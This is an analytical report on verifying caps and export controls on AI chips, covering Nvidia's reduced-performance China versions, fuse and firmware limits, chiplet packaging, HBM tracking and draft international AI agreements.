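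Limiting the links between cards would achieve less. Nvidia has already removed NVLink from its gaming cards, and PCIe has to stay because games load their data through it. BIS limited link speed in its first controls but dropped the limit in 2023, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that stayed below it.

Governments could instead look for bulk buyers. BIS already asks for the volume, value, end user and expected use in each notification for China, and it does not publish a list of eligible chips because eligibility depends partly on those facts. An authority could extend this to distributors everywhere and require a report on any buyer of, say, 100 high-end cards a year. Few gamers buy more than one card, so the rule would hardly affect them, but internet cafés and animation studios would have to explain their purchases. Distributors would pay for the record-keeping. A workshop could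 avoid the reports by buying through many small resellers, so the authority would need sales records from resellers as well. IAPS recommended requiring better checks by exporters as a condition of the licence exception.

Counting gaming cards against a production cap would be the most reliable option, because an inspector would not have to know what a chip was for. Every AD102 die would use up the same share of the cap, whether it went into a gaming card or an L40. TPP would probably be a fair measure, because the H100 has three times the RTX 4090's TPP and IAPS estimated that it was also about three times as fast at training in 2025.

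A fixed limit on the TPP Nvidia can sell could hurt gamers severely. At launch prices, Nvidia earned about six times as much per unit of TPP on an H100 as on an RTX 4090, so it would cut its best gaming cards first or raise their prices sharply. A separate allowance for gaming cards would protect gamers, but the authority would again have to decide which chips were really for gaming, and Nvidia would have a reason to stretch the definition.

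A cap based only on TPP would also cover chips that nobody meant to control. CSET's *A Growing Yard* found that 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to need notification for export to China under the existing thresholds. IAPS advised BIS to keep the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now, partly because it doubted that anyone had found a technical definition that chip designers could not get around.

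An exemption for slower cards would spare most gamers. Nvidia's mainstream RTX 5060 has a TPP of about 1,200, so a cap that counted only chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more would leave it out. Because each card has 8 GB of memory, a developer would need 2,000 of them to hold everything for a trillion-parameter training run, three times as many as with the RTX 4090. The cap would still cover the fastest cards, which are the ones the workshops want and which a small share of gamers buy.

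## Chips sold at reduced performance

A workshop can add memory when it rebuilds a gaming card, but the chip still does no more arithmetic than Nvidia advertised. Some other dies can do more than their makers advertise. US law bases a chip's total processing performance (TPP) on the maker's claims. An authority enforcing a production cap would have to decide whether to do the same or to use what the die can actually do.

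### Why one die becomes several products

Chipmakers sold one die design at several speeds long before export controls, mainly because of defects. At one defect per ten square centimetres, the yield model used earlier for Huawei's dies predicts that about 44 percent of H100-sized dies would be flawless, or 28 of the 63 on a wafer. Nvidia would discard more than half of its dies if it sold only those. It therefore designs the H100's die with 144 identical processing blocks and sells the chip with 132 of them working. With all 144 working at the same clock speed, the TPP would be about 17,300 instead of 15,800.

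Makers also sell slower versions of a chip because some customers won't pay for the fastest one. If the cheaper version sells out, the maker can switch off working blocks in good dies to produce more of it. The buyer of a slower chip therefore can't tell whether its disabled blocks are broken.

Export limits gave Nvidia a third reason to sell chips at reduced performance, and the resulting gap between what the die could do and what the product does can be much larger. The H100 has 92 percent of the arithmetic speed that its die would have with every block working. The H20, a version for China, has about 15 percent of the H100's speed.

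### Nvidia's versions for China

The first US controls, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it combined fast arithmetic with links to other chips that ran at 600 GB a second or more. The US government chose link speed because fast links make chips especially suitable for data centres and supercomputers, according to Fortune (2023). Nvidia responded with two chips that had slower links. After BIS changed the test in 2023, Nvidia reduced arithmetic speed instead.

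| Version for China | Original | What Nvidia cut | Limit it stayed under | US response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | A100 | Links, from 600 to 400 GB a second | 600 GB a second | Controlled from October 2023 |
| H800 (2023) | H100 | Links, from 900 to 400 GB a second | 600 GB a second | Controlled from October 2023 |
| RTX 4090 D (2023) | RTX 4090 | TPP, from 5,300 to 4,700 | TPP of 4,800 | None specific to the card |
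| H20 (2024) | H100 | TPP, from 15,800 to 2,370 | TPP of 2,400 | Licence required from April 2025 |

Notebookcheck reported that the A800's links differed from the A100's, but its listed computing speed and memory were the same. Nvidia would not give the exact differences between the H800 and the H100. Data Center Dynamics put the H800's links at around 300 GB a second, but the table uses 400 GB a second, the figure from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained a model on H800s and so had reason to measure the links.

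The slower links held Chinese buyers back only a little. In the earlier example of a billion-parameter model, exchanging corrections with other cards takes an H100 about 15 percent as long as its computing. For an H800 the figure would be about 33 percent, which makes each training step roughly 16 percent longer. Larger models slow down more because they have to be split across chips, but DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 H800s.

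By October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded that some uncontrolled chips offered nearly the same training capability as controlled ones. It dropped the link test and set thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. (In one reply to a commenter in the rule, BIS wrote that it had kept the link parameter, but the revised entry for AI chips does not contain it.) Nvidia had by then shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China, according to SemiAnalysis.

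Without a link test, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full link speed of 900 GB a second. It also gave the H20 faster memory, at about 4,000 GB a second against the H100's 3,350. The faster memory explains why the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank citing SemiAnalysis, could describe the H20 as about 20 percent faster than the H100 at running trained models. The H100 was still much better for training.

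The H20's large die also helped it pass the density test. The chip reportedly uses the H100's 814 mm² die, which gives it a density of about 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2. If Nvidia had achieved the same performance with a die smaller than 740 mm², the H20 would have needed a licence or a notification. The rule counts idle circuits as part of the die area, so it treated a large, mostly idle die more leniently than a smaller, fully used die with the same performance.

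In early 2025, Chinese companies reportedly ordered about 1.3 million H20s. The order equaled about 200,000 H100s by TPP, but about 1.6 million by memory speed. The Institute for Progress argued that BIS could stop it without a new rule, because US law already barred exports for supercomputers in China above 200 petaflops (200 quadrillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers) in a limited space. It calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that level, so the buyers would have needed almost 500 separate clusters to stay legal. That calculation uses Nvidia's rating for a shortened 32-bit format. Using the rating for ordinary 32-bit numbers raises the limit to about 4,500 chips and lowers the number of clusters to about 300, which is still implausible.

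In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips could be used in a supercomputer there. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The government began granting licences that August, and in January 2026 it opened the way for exports of the much faster H200.

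The RTX 4090 D is a milder case, with 114 working blocks instead of the RTX 4090's 128, out of 144 on the die. Nvidia said it had consulted the US government during development. The performance density of about 7.7 is high enough for the upper tier, and the card falls outside that tier only because it is a gaming card with a TPP below 4,800. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) expected the October 2023 rule to cover the L40S, a data-centre card with the same die design.

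US officials hoped to discourage such redesigns. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (PC Gamer, *US gov fires a warning shot at Nvidia*). Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) had interpreted the October rules as a signal to chip designers not to bother with a high-performance chip for China. Nvidia still made about a million H20s before the licence requirement was imposed, 16 months after Raimondo's warning.

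### Where the limit sits

The 2022 link test covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the controlled speed, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), so a chip sold with slower links was still covered if it could be programmed to reach that speed. An Nvidia spokesperson said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, as TechYes (2022) relayed from Reuters. The TPP test has no such wording, although whether a buyer can undo a reduction matters just as much for arithmetic performance.

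| Where the limit sits | What it would take to lift it | What a microscope shows |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | New photomasks and new wafers | Fewer arithmetic units |
| Circuits disabled with fuses | Getting past the fuses, if the design allows it | All the units |
| Firmware on the card | Other firmware that the chip accepts | All the units |
| Driver on the computer | Another driver | All the units |

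A different layout is the safest option for an inspector, because nobody can switch on a circuit that the fab never printed. It is also the most expensive. The maker needs another tape-out and a new set of photomasks, which probably cost tens of millions of dollars at 5 nanometres, and it can't use the leftover dies in its faster products.

Chipmakers routinely switch off faulty blocks during testing by burning fuses, which are tiny connections on the die. A Dell support note copied by BugZero describes server software that miscounted a processor's cores because AMD had disabled the first set during production. Disabling is not always permanent. Around 2009, some owners of AMD's Phenom II processors turned disabled cores back on, and in many cases the cores worked.

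Firmware, the built-in software that sets up a chip when it starts, is easier to change. The server maker Supermicro (2009) told customers that they could disable processor cores in firmware and enable them again when needed. Makers of modern graphics chips lock the firmware so that the chip accepts only versions they have signed. This may stop customers from lifting a performance limit, but the maker still can.

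The H20's published speed is about a third lower than the H100's on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic but 85 percent lower on 16-bit matrix arithmetic. Switching off whole blocks would have cut both by the same share, so Nvidia must have restricted the matrix units in particular. The specifications do not show whether it did so with fuses or in firmware. The RTX 5090 D, the gaming card that followed the RTX 4090 D, is a similar case. It has as many processor cores as the ordinary RTX 5090 but an AI rating 29 percent lower, which puts its TPP at about 4,750.

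As sold, a million H20s have the same total TPP as 150,000 H100s. If their dies are H100 dies with working but restricted units, a buyer who could undo the limit would have up to the TPP of a million H100s.

### The cryptocurrency limiter

In February 2021, Nvidia tried a limit that relied partly on software. People were buying graphics cards in bulk to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which means earning it by running calculations. Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 gaming card would detect these calculations and run them at half speed, to leave more cards for gamers.

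The mining limiter on Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3060 combined changes to the hardware, the firmware and the driver, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Nvidia had promised a "secure handshake" between the three, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*. The limiter failed within about a month, when Nvidia itself published a driver for software developers in mid-March that removed the limit in some configurations, as bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) and others reported. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating. It put a revised limiter on later cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its software had restored full speed on most of them.

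Limiting mining was harder than capping an AI chip, because the limiter had to recognise one kind of calculation without slowing games, whereas a cap on TPP can slow all matrix arithmetic. Hundreds of thousands of owners also stood to earn money by defeating the limiter. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* concluded that software protection is only as strong as its weakest link.

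Nvidia was the weakest point in this case, because it accidentally leaked an unlimited version that its engineers needed for their own work. Any company that limits its chips in software will probably keep such a version, and under a production cap it might gain from a leak. An authority should therefore disregard driver limits and rely on firmware limits only as far as it trusts the maker.

### Benchmarks, unit counts and witnessed testing

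The simplest check is to time a large matrix multiplication on a sample of chips and compare the result with the declared speed. This would catch a maker that understates a chip's speed on its datasheet. It would miss capacity that the maker has temporarily disabled, and it could miss a chip programmed to slow down during tests, since the RTX 3060 could already detect one kind of calculation. Inspectors could make this evasion harder by writing their own test programs and changing them often.

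A benchmark is also imprecise near a threshold, because no real program reaches a chip's theoretical peak. If the best test reaches 80 percent of that peak, a chip declared at a TPP of 2,370 would exceed its declared speed only if its true peak was above about 2,960, well over the 2,400 limit. Clock speed adds to the uncertainty, because graphics cards often run slightly above their rated clock when they are cool enough. The RTX 4090 D would cross a TPP of 4,800 if it ran 2 percent faster than its rated clock.

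Inspectors could instead count the arithmetic units on the die, using methods described in a later section. Multiplying the count by the clock speed gives the chip's highest possible rate of multiply-accumulates, which sets an upper limit on its TPP.

The H100's 132 working blocks contain 270,336 units for 16-bit numbers. At 1.83 billion cycles a second, they perform 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, for a TPP of about 15,800. Counting every unit on the die, working or not, gives 294,912 units and a TPP of 17,300. The clock speed has to come from the maker or a test.

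The count includes dormant units, but it can't distinguish broken units from working ones that are switched off. For the H100, this overstates the TPP by only 9 percent. An H20 with the same die would be assigned the H100's TPP, which is right if someone can restore the disabled units but about seven times too high if nobody can. Under the US foundry rule, by contrast, Nvidia can clear the H20 with a datasheet.

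An authority could settle whether a performance cut is permanent by having an inspector witness it. The packaging firm or test house already checks every chip, and often burns the fuses at the same stage. An inspector there could confirm which blocks the maker disabled and record the chip's serial number. A production run of a million chips a year comes to about 2,700 a day, so inspectors would mostly read the test machines' records and watch a sample in person.

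The United States has already added an extra stop at about this stage. BIS requires H200s going to China to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which also lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026). Reuters reported that the laboratory would also confirm the chips' technical capabilities. An authority could check the fuses during such a visit.

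A witness would still miss dies that the maker sends to an undeclared test line. A burned fuse might also only set a marker that the firmware checks, and new firmware could then restore the circuit. The witness would need the maker's design documents to tell whether a fuse works this way, and an independent laboratory should try to restore a few finished chips before the authority accepts the method.

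A production cap could require the maker to prove that a chip's circuits are disabled. The authority would count every die at the speed of its full layout and subtract only for circuits that a witness had seen the maker permanently disable. The deduction for an H100 would be 8 percent, so Nvidia might not bother to claim it. For an H20 it would be about 86 percent. Without it, each H20 would use up as much of the cap as an H100, which sells for more than twice the price.

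## Chiplets and the Ascend 910C: counting the package, not the die

An inspector who watches a maker burn fuses learns the maximum performance of one die. That is enough for an H20, whose package holds a single processor die. Many newer accelerators hold two, eight or more dies, and the foundry that makes them may never see them together.

### How several dies become one processor

A packaging firm usually sets the dies side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them, and bonds the HBM next to them. The dies can come from different processes and different companies. Intel's Ponte Vecchio, a data-centre processor from 2023, combined 47 pieces of silicon that Intel and TSMC made on five processes. TSMC could have declared every wafer it made for Ponte Vecchio without revealing what the product was.

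For now, one company normally knows a package's whole design. In today's packages, one vendor designs nearly all the chiplets and another makes them, according to *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026). They expect system designers to start buying chiplets from several companies. A firm that sold a compute chiplet on the open market might then not know what it was used in.

AMD's MI300X, launched in December 2023, has eight compute dies on top of four larger dies that handle memory and communication, with eight HBM stacks around them. Its 2025 successor, the MI355X, also has eight compute dies. Each MI300X compute die is about 115 mm², slightly larger than a phone processor, and has about 16 billion transistors by the area method, while AMD gives 146 billion for the whole package. The package has a TPP of about 20,900, a third more than Nvidia's H100. TSMC makes all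 twelve dies and joins them, so it knows what the product is.

Huawei's Ascend 910C package contains eight HBM stacks and two of the compute dies that Huawei sells singly in the 910B. Huawei rates each die at 376 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a TPP of about 6,000, so the package has a TPP of about 12,000, or three-quarters of the H100's. Notebookcheck puts the 910C's performance at only about half the H100's, perhaps because real programs fall further short of peak speed on Huawei's chip.

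The link between the 910C's two dies carries 540 GB a second, counting both directions, while the link between the two dies of Nvidia's B200 carries about 10,000. The 910C works despite this slow link because each die has its own four HBM stacks and can do most of its work without the other.

The number of dies is therefore a poor guide to the number of accelerators. Patel and colleagues note that the dies Huawei got from TSMC fit either product, so 2.9 million of them could become 2.9 million 910Bs or 1.45 million 910Cs. Their combined TPP is about 17 billion in both cases, so an inspector would need to know how Huawei packaged the dies to check a cap on the number of accelerators, but not to check a cap on total TPP.

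### Two dies below the limit

Packaging matters most when a rule exempts small chips. Each 910C die exceeds the US limits by itself, so the 910C is not an example. Suppose instead that the first section's die, with a TPP of 1,500, measures 160 mm² on a 5-nanometre process, and that a designer puts two such dies in one package for data centres.

| | One die | Two dies in one package | US limit |
|---|---|---|---|
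| Transistors, by the area method | 22 billion | 44 billion | 30 billion |
| TPP | 1,500 | 3,000 | 1,600, if the density is at least 5.92 |
| Performance density | 9.4 | 9.4 | 5.92 |

Joining the dies doubles the transistors and the TPP but leaves the density unchanged, because the area doubles too. The single die was already dense enough for the upper tier and missed it only because its TPP was too low.

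The US rules would cover the 910C, because both the TPP formula and the foundry rule's transistor limit add up all the dies in a package. A foundry that ships bare dies cannot make that count itself, so it depends on an approved packaging firm. The Bureau of Industry and Security approved only firms headquartered outside China and the other embargoed countries, so a customer cannot clear its dies with a statement from a Chinese packaging firm.

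The weakness is that the foundry ships bare dies before the package that the packaging firm vouches for exists. Foundries report the quantities they sell to authorized designers, but the rule does not require packaging firms to report how many packages they built from those dies. An authority enforcing a cap would need both numbers.

Adding up TPP only within a package is also somewhat arbitrary. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 of its 910Cs with fast links, partly to make up for the weakness of each one, but they still count as 384 separate chips under the rules. A designer could also leave two small dies in separate packages and connect them on a circuit board, although the connection would be slower. A production cap without a minimum TPP would avoid the problem, but it would also cover phone processors.

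### What a compute die has to carry

A die meant for a larger accelerator needs a fast way to get data, either from its own HBM or through other dies in the package. Both require a great many connections. One HBM stack has 1,024 data wires. In the 910C's generation of memory, each wire carries about 3.2 gigabits a second, so a stack delivers

1,024 × 3.2 ÷ 8 ≈ 410 GB a second

A phone processor usually has 64 data wires to its memory, while each 910C die has 4,096.

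These connections affect the layout of the die. Each HBM stack needs a strip of interface circuits, usually at the edge of the die, and an array of contacts roughly 50 micrometres apart, compared with 100 or more for ordinary chip contacts. An inspector could see the contacts on a bare die with an optical microscope, without stripping any layers, and compare their pattern with that of the declared product.

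Apple's M1 Max, a laptop processor from October 2021, shows how much such marks can reveal. Within two months, outsiders had photographed the die and found a strip along one edge that Apple had left out of its own published picture. In March 2022 Apple announced the M1 Ultra, which is two M1 Max dies connected through that strip.

The same example shows the risk of a false alarm. The M1 Ultra has 114 billion transistors and a very wide link between its dies, but its TPP is only about 850, and Apple sold it in desktop computers. Some server processors also contain several dies, and some networking chips use HBM. An inspector should treat wide connections as a reason to count the arithmetic units.

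An inspector who looked only for HBM interfaces could miss a compute die like the MI300X's, because AMD put the memory interfaces in the dies underneath. The compute dies can be recognised by a dense field of copper pads, only about 9 micrometres apart, that connect them to the die below. A foundry that made only one of the two kinds of die would see either a lot of arithmetic circuitry with no memory interfaces or memory interfaces with little arithmetic circuitry, and either should prompt a question about the other parts of the package.

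### What a foundry can infer from part of a chip

Research on split manufacturing tests how much a factory can work out from an incomplete chip. One foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring layers, and a second adds the upper wiring. The designer wants to use the first foundry's advanced machines without giving it enough information to copy the chip or tamper with it. Carnegie Mellon and Stanford proposed the method to the US defence research agency DARPA around 2006, according to Perez and Pagliarini's *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020).

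Li, Knechtel and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective*, took the position of a dishonest first foundry. They laid out public test circuits with commercial design software and cut each layout after the first or third wiring layer. They trained a neural network on nine other circuits to guess the missing connections. For each loose end, the network chose among up to 31 likely partners, using distances, wire lengths, electrical load and pictures of the surrounding layout. Position helps because design software tends to put connected parts close together.

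The network restored 11 percent of the missing connections on average after a cut at the first layer and 66 percent after a cut at the third. On the largest circuit, it restored only 5 and 24 percent. The averages leave out the circuits, mostly the largest, on which an older method used for comparison ran out of time. Over all 16 circuits, the averages would be about 10 and 61 percent.

Attacks in other studies also did much worse on large circuits. Perez and Pagliarini report that the first published attack restored every connection in a circuit of six gates (the basic logic elements) and 94 percent in one of about 3,500. On a circuit of 847,000 gates, the best of four later methods restored 5.5 percent. Reviews disagree about the first attack's average, which Perez and Pagliarini give as 96 percent and *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) gives as 87 percent. Li and colleagues'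 largest circuit has about 94,000 gates, and a die like Sophgo's has roughly 100,000 times as many transistors. A foundry is therefore unlikely to be able to reconstruct a modern accelerator this way.

An inspector has an easier task, because recognising an accelerator does not require seeing every wire. The first foundry sees all the transistors, and an accelerator has thousands of copies of the same arithmetic block. Perez and Pagliarini add that on-chip memory typically needs four or five wiring layers, so a designer would have to either split the chip above those layers, which shows the foundry complete memory blocks, or split it lower and redesign the memory. Li and colleagues did not test whether a partial layout reveals a chip's purpose, so this is an inference, but a fairly safe one for accelerators, which are among the most repetitive chips that fabs make.

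Splitting a processor into chiplets hides less than splitting its layers. Williams and colleagues describe designs that put the wiring between chiplets in the interposer, so that the chiplets' foundries cannot work out the whole system. But each foundry has every layer of its own die and can count the arithmetic units on it. The interposer's maker and the packaging firm learn how many copies of the die go into a package and what sits beside them, but the foundry does not.

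Designers have legitimate reasons for this secrecy, such as protecting their work from theft. An authority that demanded the full system design from every foundry would remove a protection that some customers, including defence firms, want. The number of dies and memory stacks in each package reveals much less, and an authority could get it from the packaging firm.

### Interposers, memory stacks and finished packages

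A single interposer for a package like the 910C would measure about 2,500 mm², because it has to hold two 666 mm² compute dies and eight HBM stacks of about 110 mm² each, some 2,200 mm² in all. By the formula in the first section, about 15 such interposers fit on a wafer, so 100,000 packages would need about 6,700 interposer wafers. At the 49 percent yield estimated earlier for Huawei's dies at TSMC, the 200,000 compute dies would take about 5,100 more wafers. To hide the accelerators, a manufacturer would have to hide both sets of wafers.

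At the largest packaging firms, 6,700 wafers would not stand out. Industry estimates put TSMC's capacity for this kind of packaging at roughly 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, so the hidden order would take TSMC less than three days. An inspector would have to match individual orders to find it, because comparing a firm's capacity with its total output would not reveal it. At a small packaging firm, the same order might fill the line for months.

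HBM contacts follow a published industry pattern, so an inspector with a bare interposer could also count the places for memory and measure the spaces left for dies. However, the fab that makes the interposer may not have to declare anything. Williams and colleagues write that even interposers with circuits of their own typically use 65- or 90-nanometre processes, and BIS's foundry rule covers only 16 nanometres and below. A production cap would need a separate rule requiring older fabs to report orders for very large interposers.

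HBM is easier to track because few companies make it. SK Hynix, Samsung and the US company Micron supply nearly all of it, and China's CXMT is starting production. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks by September 2025, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. About 7 million of Samsung's stacks arrived in the month between the US announcing controls on HBM in December 2024 and those controls taking full effect. An authority that started counting in January 2025 would have missed most of China's supply unless it also made buyers declare their existing stocks.

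An authority can also check the number of dies against the number of HBM stacks. The 910B has one die and four stacks, and the 910C has two dies and eight stacks, so both use four stacks per die. The table applies this ratio to Patel and colleagues' shipment estimates. It counts all 2024 units as 910Bs, as most of them were, and also counts the 2025 units that were not 910Cs as 910Bs.

| | Accelerators | Compute dies | HBM stacks |
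|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, as 910Bs | 507,000 | 0.5 million | 2.0 million |
| 2025, 910Bs | 152,000 | 0.15 million | 0.6 million |
| 2025, 910Cs | 653,000 | 1.3 million | 5.2 million |
| Total | 1.3 million | 2.0 million | 7.9 million |

That leaves about 5 million of the 13 million stacks. Patel and colleagues nevertheless expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Both estimates can be right if other Chinese chip designers used the rest, or if Huawei had used some before 2024. But 5 million stacks would be enough for nearly 1.3 million more Ascend dies, with as much TPP as almost 500,000 H100s. To tell these explanations apart, an authority would need records from every firm in China that packages HBM.

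Ordinary losses would make the comparison less exact. A fault in one part can ruin the whole package, including its good dies and memory. If each part is attached successfully 99 percent of the time, a 910C with ten parts survives assembly about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰), and an MI300X with twenty parts about 82 percent. A packaging firm could therefore report scrapping one package in ten, or even one in five, without arousing suspicion. Inspectors should ask to see the scrapped packages, since a firm could otherwise report good ones as scrap.

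The US controls on HBM have a similar gap. They cover stacks shipped alone, but not stacks in a package whose main function is processing. Patel and colleagues allege that two suppliers used this route to send HBM into China inside chips that did not work, and they believe the shipments stopped after they exposed the practice. A transistor count would not catch such a package, because its processor can be small. An authority that recorded how many stacks were in every exported package would notice a weak processor with far more memory than it could use.

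Memory will be a weaker checkpoint if more companies learn to make it. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Later in September 2025, Huawei announced that its next accelerator, the Ascend 950PR, would use HBM developed by Huawei itself. If Huawei can produce that memory in quantity, the Korean and American makers' sales records will be of little use for estimating how many accelerators it builds.

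## Draft agreements that depend on recognising AI chips

An authority that can count dies and memory stacks still has to know which of them fall under its cap. Three recent proposals for controlling AI internationally depend on telling AI chips from other chips, but none yet defines an AI chip exactly.

### Three proposals

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American non-profit that expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up training. Inspectors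 would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

The draft defines AI chips as "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations" and adds that other hardware may count if someone can effectively repurpose it. It leaves the precise definition to an unwritten annex. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no "bright line" separates AI chips from other chips.

They avoid this problem for existing chips by regulating groups of chips. Any group with more than 16 times the computing speed or memory of an H100 (a combined TPP of about 253,000, or 1,280 GB of memory) would have to be in a monitored facility. A developer using a group at the computing speed limit would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

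Regulating groups of chips settles some arguments about individual chips but creates others. Forty-eight RTX 4090 gaming cards exceed the speed limit, so a computer shop with a pallet of them might have to become a monitored facility. If a workshop has doubled each card's memory to 48 GB, 27 cards exceed the memory limit. The draft also counts NPUs, the processors that do AI arithmetic in phones and laptops, as AI chips. On a literal reading, 161 iPhone 15 Pros in a stockroom, with 8 GB each, would exceed the memory limit. The annex would presumably exclude phones, but that would require a definition of a phone.

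The group test does not help at a fab, because a single wafer of Apple's A17 Pro phone processors has a TPP of a little over 200,000. The draft therefore has a separate article on production. The coalition's technical body would monitor every plant that makes AI chips or could make them, and would follow each new chip until its owner installs it in a declared facility. Monitoring would cover logic dies, HBM, testing, packaging and assembly. The draft leaves the methods to another annex, so it does not specify what an inspector would do inside a fab.

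Under these rules, members could sell each other advanced chips that are not AI chips without restriction. If an accelerator left the fab labelled as a networking chip, it would be missing from the production figures and nobody would track it afterwards.

If inspectors could not track production at a plant, the plant would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition could also cap annual production at enough to replace old chips and allow some expansion. If monitoring proved unworkable everywhere, Scher and colleagues suggest a ban on all new AI chips. They acknowledge that inspectors would still have to check that the remaining fabs were not making AI chips, so even the ban depends on recognising them.

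The second proposal, which has nearly the same provisions, is a treaty text published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Article II of the treaty includes the limit of 16 H100s but counts only speed, so a workshop could keep 47 of the rebuilt RTX 4090s instead of 26. The notes recommend starting with HBM plants, logic fabs, the later assembly steps and the machines that print the finest patterns. The fallback is again a ban on new AI chips.

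In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who work at the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, compare eight proposals, including the MIRI draft. They write that an agreement must specify which chips to track, but they do not define a covered chip themselves. Their analysis covers only AI accelerators, not gaming GPUs or CPUs (the general-purpose processors that run most computers).

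By their count, six of the eight proposals would track chip production, and three would send inspectors into fabs. Only two would cap production, and neither of those includes fab inspections. That count may be too strict, because one of the two is the MIRI draft, whose monitoring of plants could well include inspections. It still suggests that few people have worked out how to check a cap at the fabs.

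Koopmanschap and Barten would track each accelerator from fabrication to installation and halt production at any fab where this is impossible. In the worst case they would halt all production of new AI chips, which they consider feasible because only a handful of plants make them. They expect hidden data centres to be the harder problem. They argue that if tracking works, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

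That argument assumes that inspectors recognise every accelerator leaving a fab. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. The dies for 10,000 H100s would fit on about 160 wafers, or seven 25-wafer boxes, if every die worked. One mislabelled order of that size could equip a data centre that satellites might miss.

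### Easy to recognise or hard to define

According to the notes to the book's treaty, the same processes produce AI chips and phone chips, but the two are "easily differentiated", mainly by AI chips' large HBM capacity and specialised units for matrix multiplication. The same passage appears in the paper by Scher and colleagues, so the two documents count as one claim from one institute. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that an inspector can hardly tell a chip's function from its outward characteristics. Both statements can be true, because matrix units are visible in the silicon or the design file but not on the outside of a package.

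IAPS was much less hopeful in its study of gaming cards, which called it "highly difficult" to write precise technical classifications that GPU designers could not get around.

An earlier MIRI paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested identifying AI chips the way US export controls do. An international agreement that did so would also have the problem IAPS describes.

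MIRI is describing current chips, most of which were not designed to look like something else, and notes that designs will change, while IAPS is considering designers who know the rule and want their chips to fall outside it. MIRI's claim can be tested on chips already on sale.

### Seven chips compared

The H100 and Groq's first chip are both AI accelerators, but the Groq chip has no HBM. The other five are a gaming GPU, a phone processor, a Bitcoin-mining chip, a network switch chip and the processor from Tesla's 2019 car computer. Most figures come from the chips' makers or are derived from the makers' figures. The area and power of Broadcom's Tomahawk 4 and the transistor count of Intel's mining chip are estimates.

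| Chip | Die area (mm²) | Transistors (billion) | HBM | TPP | Links, both directions (GB a second) | Interposer | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 814 | 80 | Yes | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | 700 |
| Groq, first chip | 725 | 27 | No | 6,000 | 480 | No | About 300 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming) | 609 | 76 | No | 5,300 | 64 | No | 450 |
| Apple A17 Pro (phone) | 104 | 19 | No | 350 | None | No | About 10 |
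| Intel Bonanza Mine (Bitcoin) | 14 | 1.3 | No | 0 | Slow | No | 8 |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 4 (network switch) | 340 or more | 31 | No | About 0 | 6,400 | No | 300 to 450 |
| Tesla FSD chip (car) | 260 | 6 | No | 590 | Slow | No | 36 |

A die-area limit of 600 mm² would cover both accelerators, but also the RTX 4090. It would miss the compute dies in AMD's MI300X, which are about the size of a phone processor. An inspector could ignore very small dies unless many went into one package, because even at the H100's performance density, a 14 mm² die would have a TPP of only about 270.

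The US foundry rule's limit of 30 billion transistors misses the Groq chip but covers the Tomahawk 4 and the RTX 4090. The Tomahawk 4 is a switch chip that uses its transistors to move and store data packets, so transistor count alone is a poor measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do.

**HBM.** Of the seven chips, only the H100 has HBM. Testing for HBM raises no false alarms here, but it misses Groq's chip, which stores a model's values in memory on the die itself. That memory holds only about 0.23 GB, so a 70 GB model would need around 300 chips. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of its verification work describes a growing market for chips specialised in running trained models, such as Groq's. MIRI thinks such chips would probably be inefficient for training from scratch, though a determined state might still use them for it.

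Other accelerators also do without HBM. Nvidia's Rubin CPX, announced in September 2025, has 128 GB of the kind of memory the company puts in gaming cards. Tesla's D1, which it designed to train the models for its cars, has no HBM in its package either. CSET listed the D1 as a CPU that may need a full export licence, which shows that even a specialist can put an accelerator in another category.

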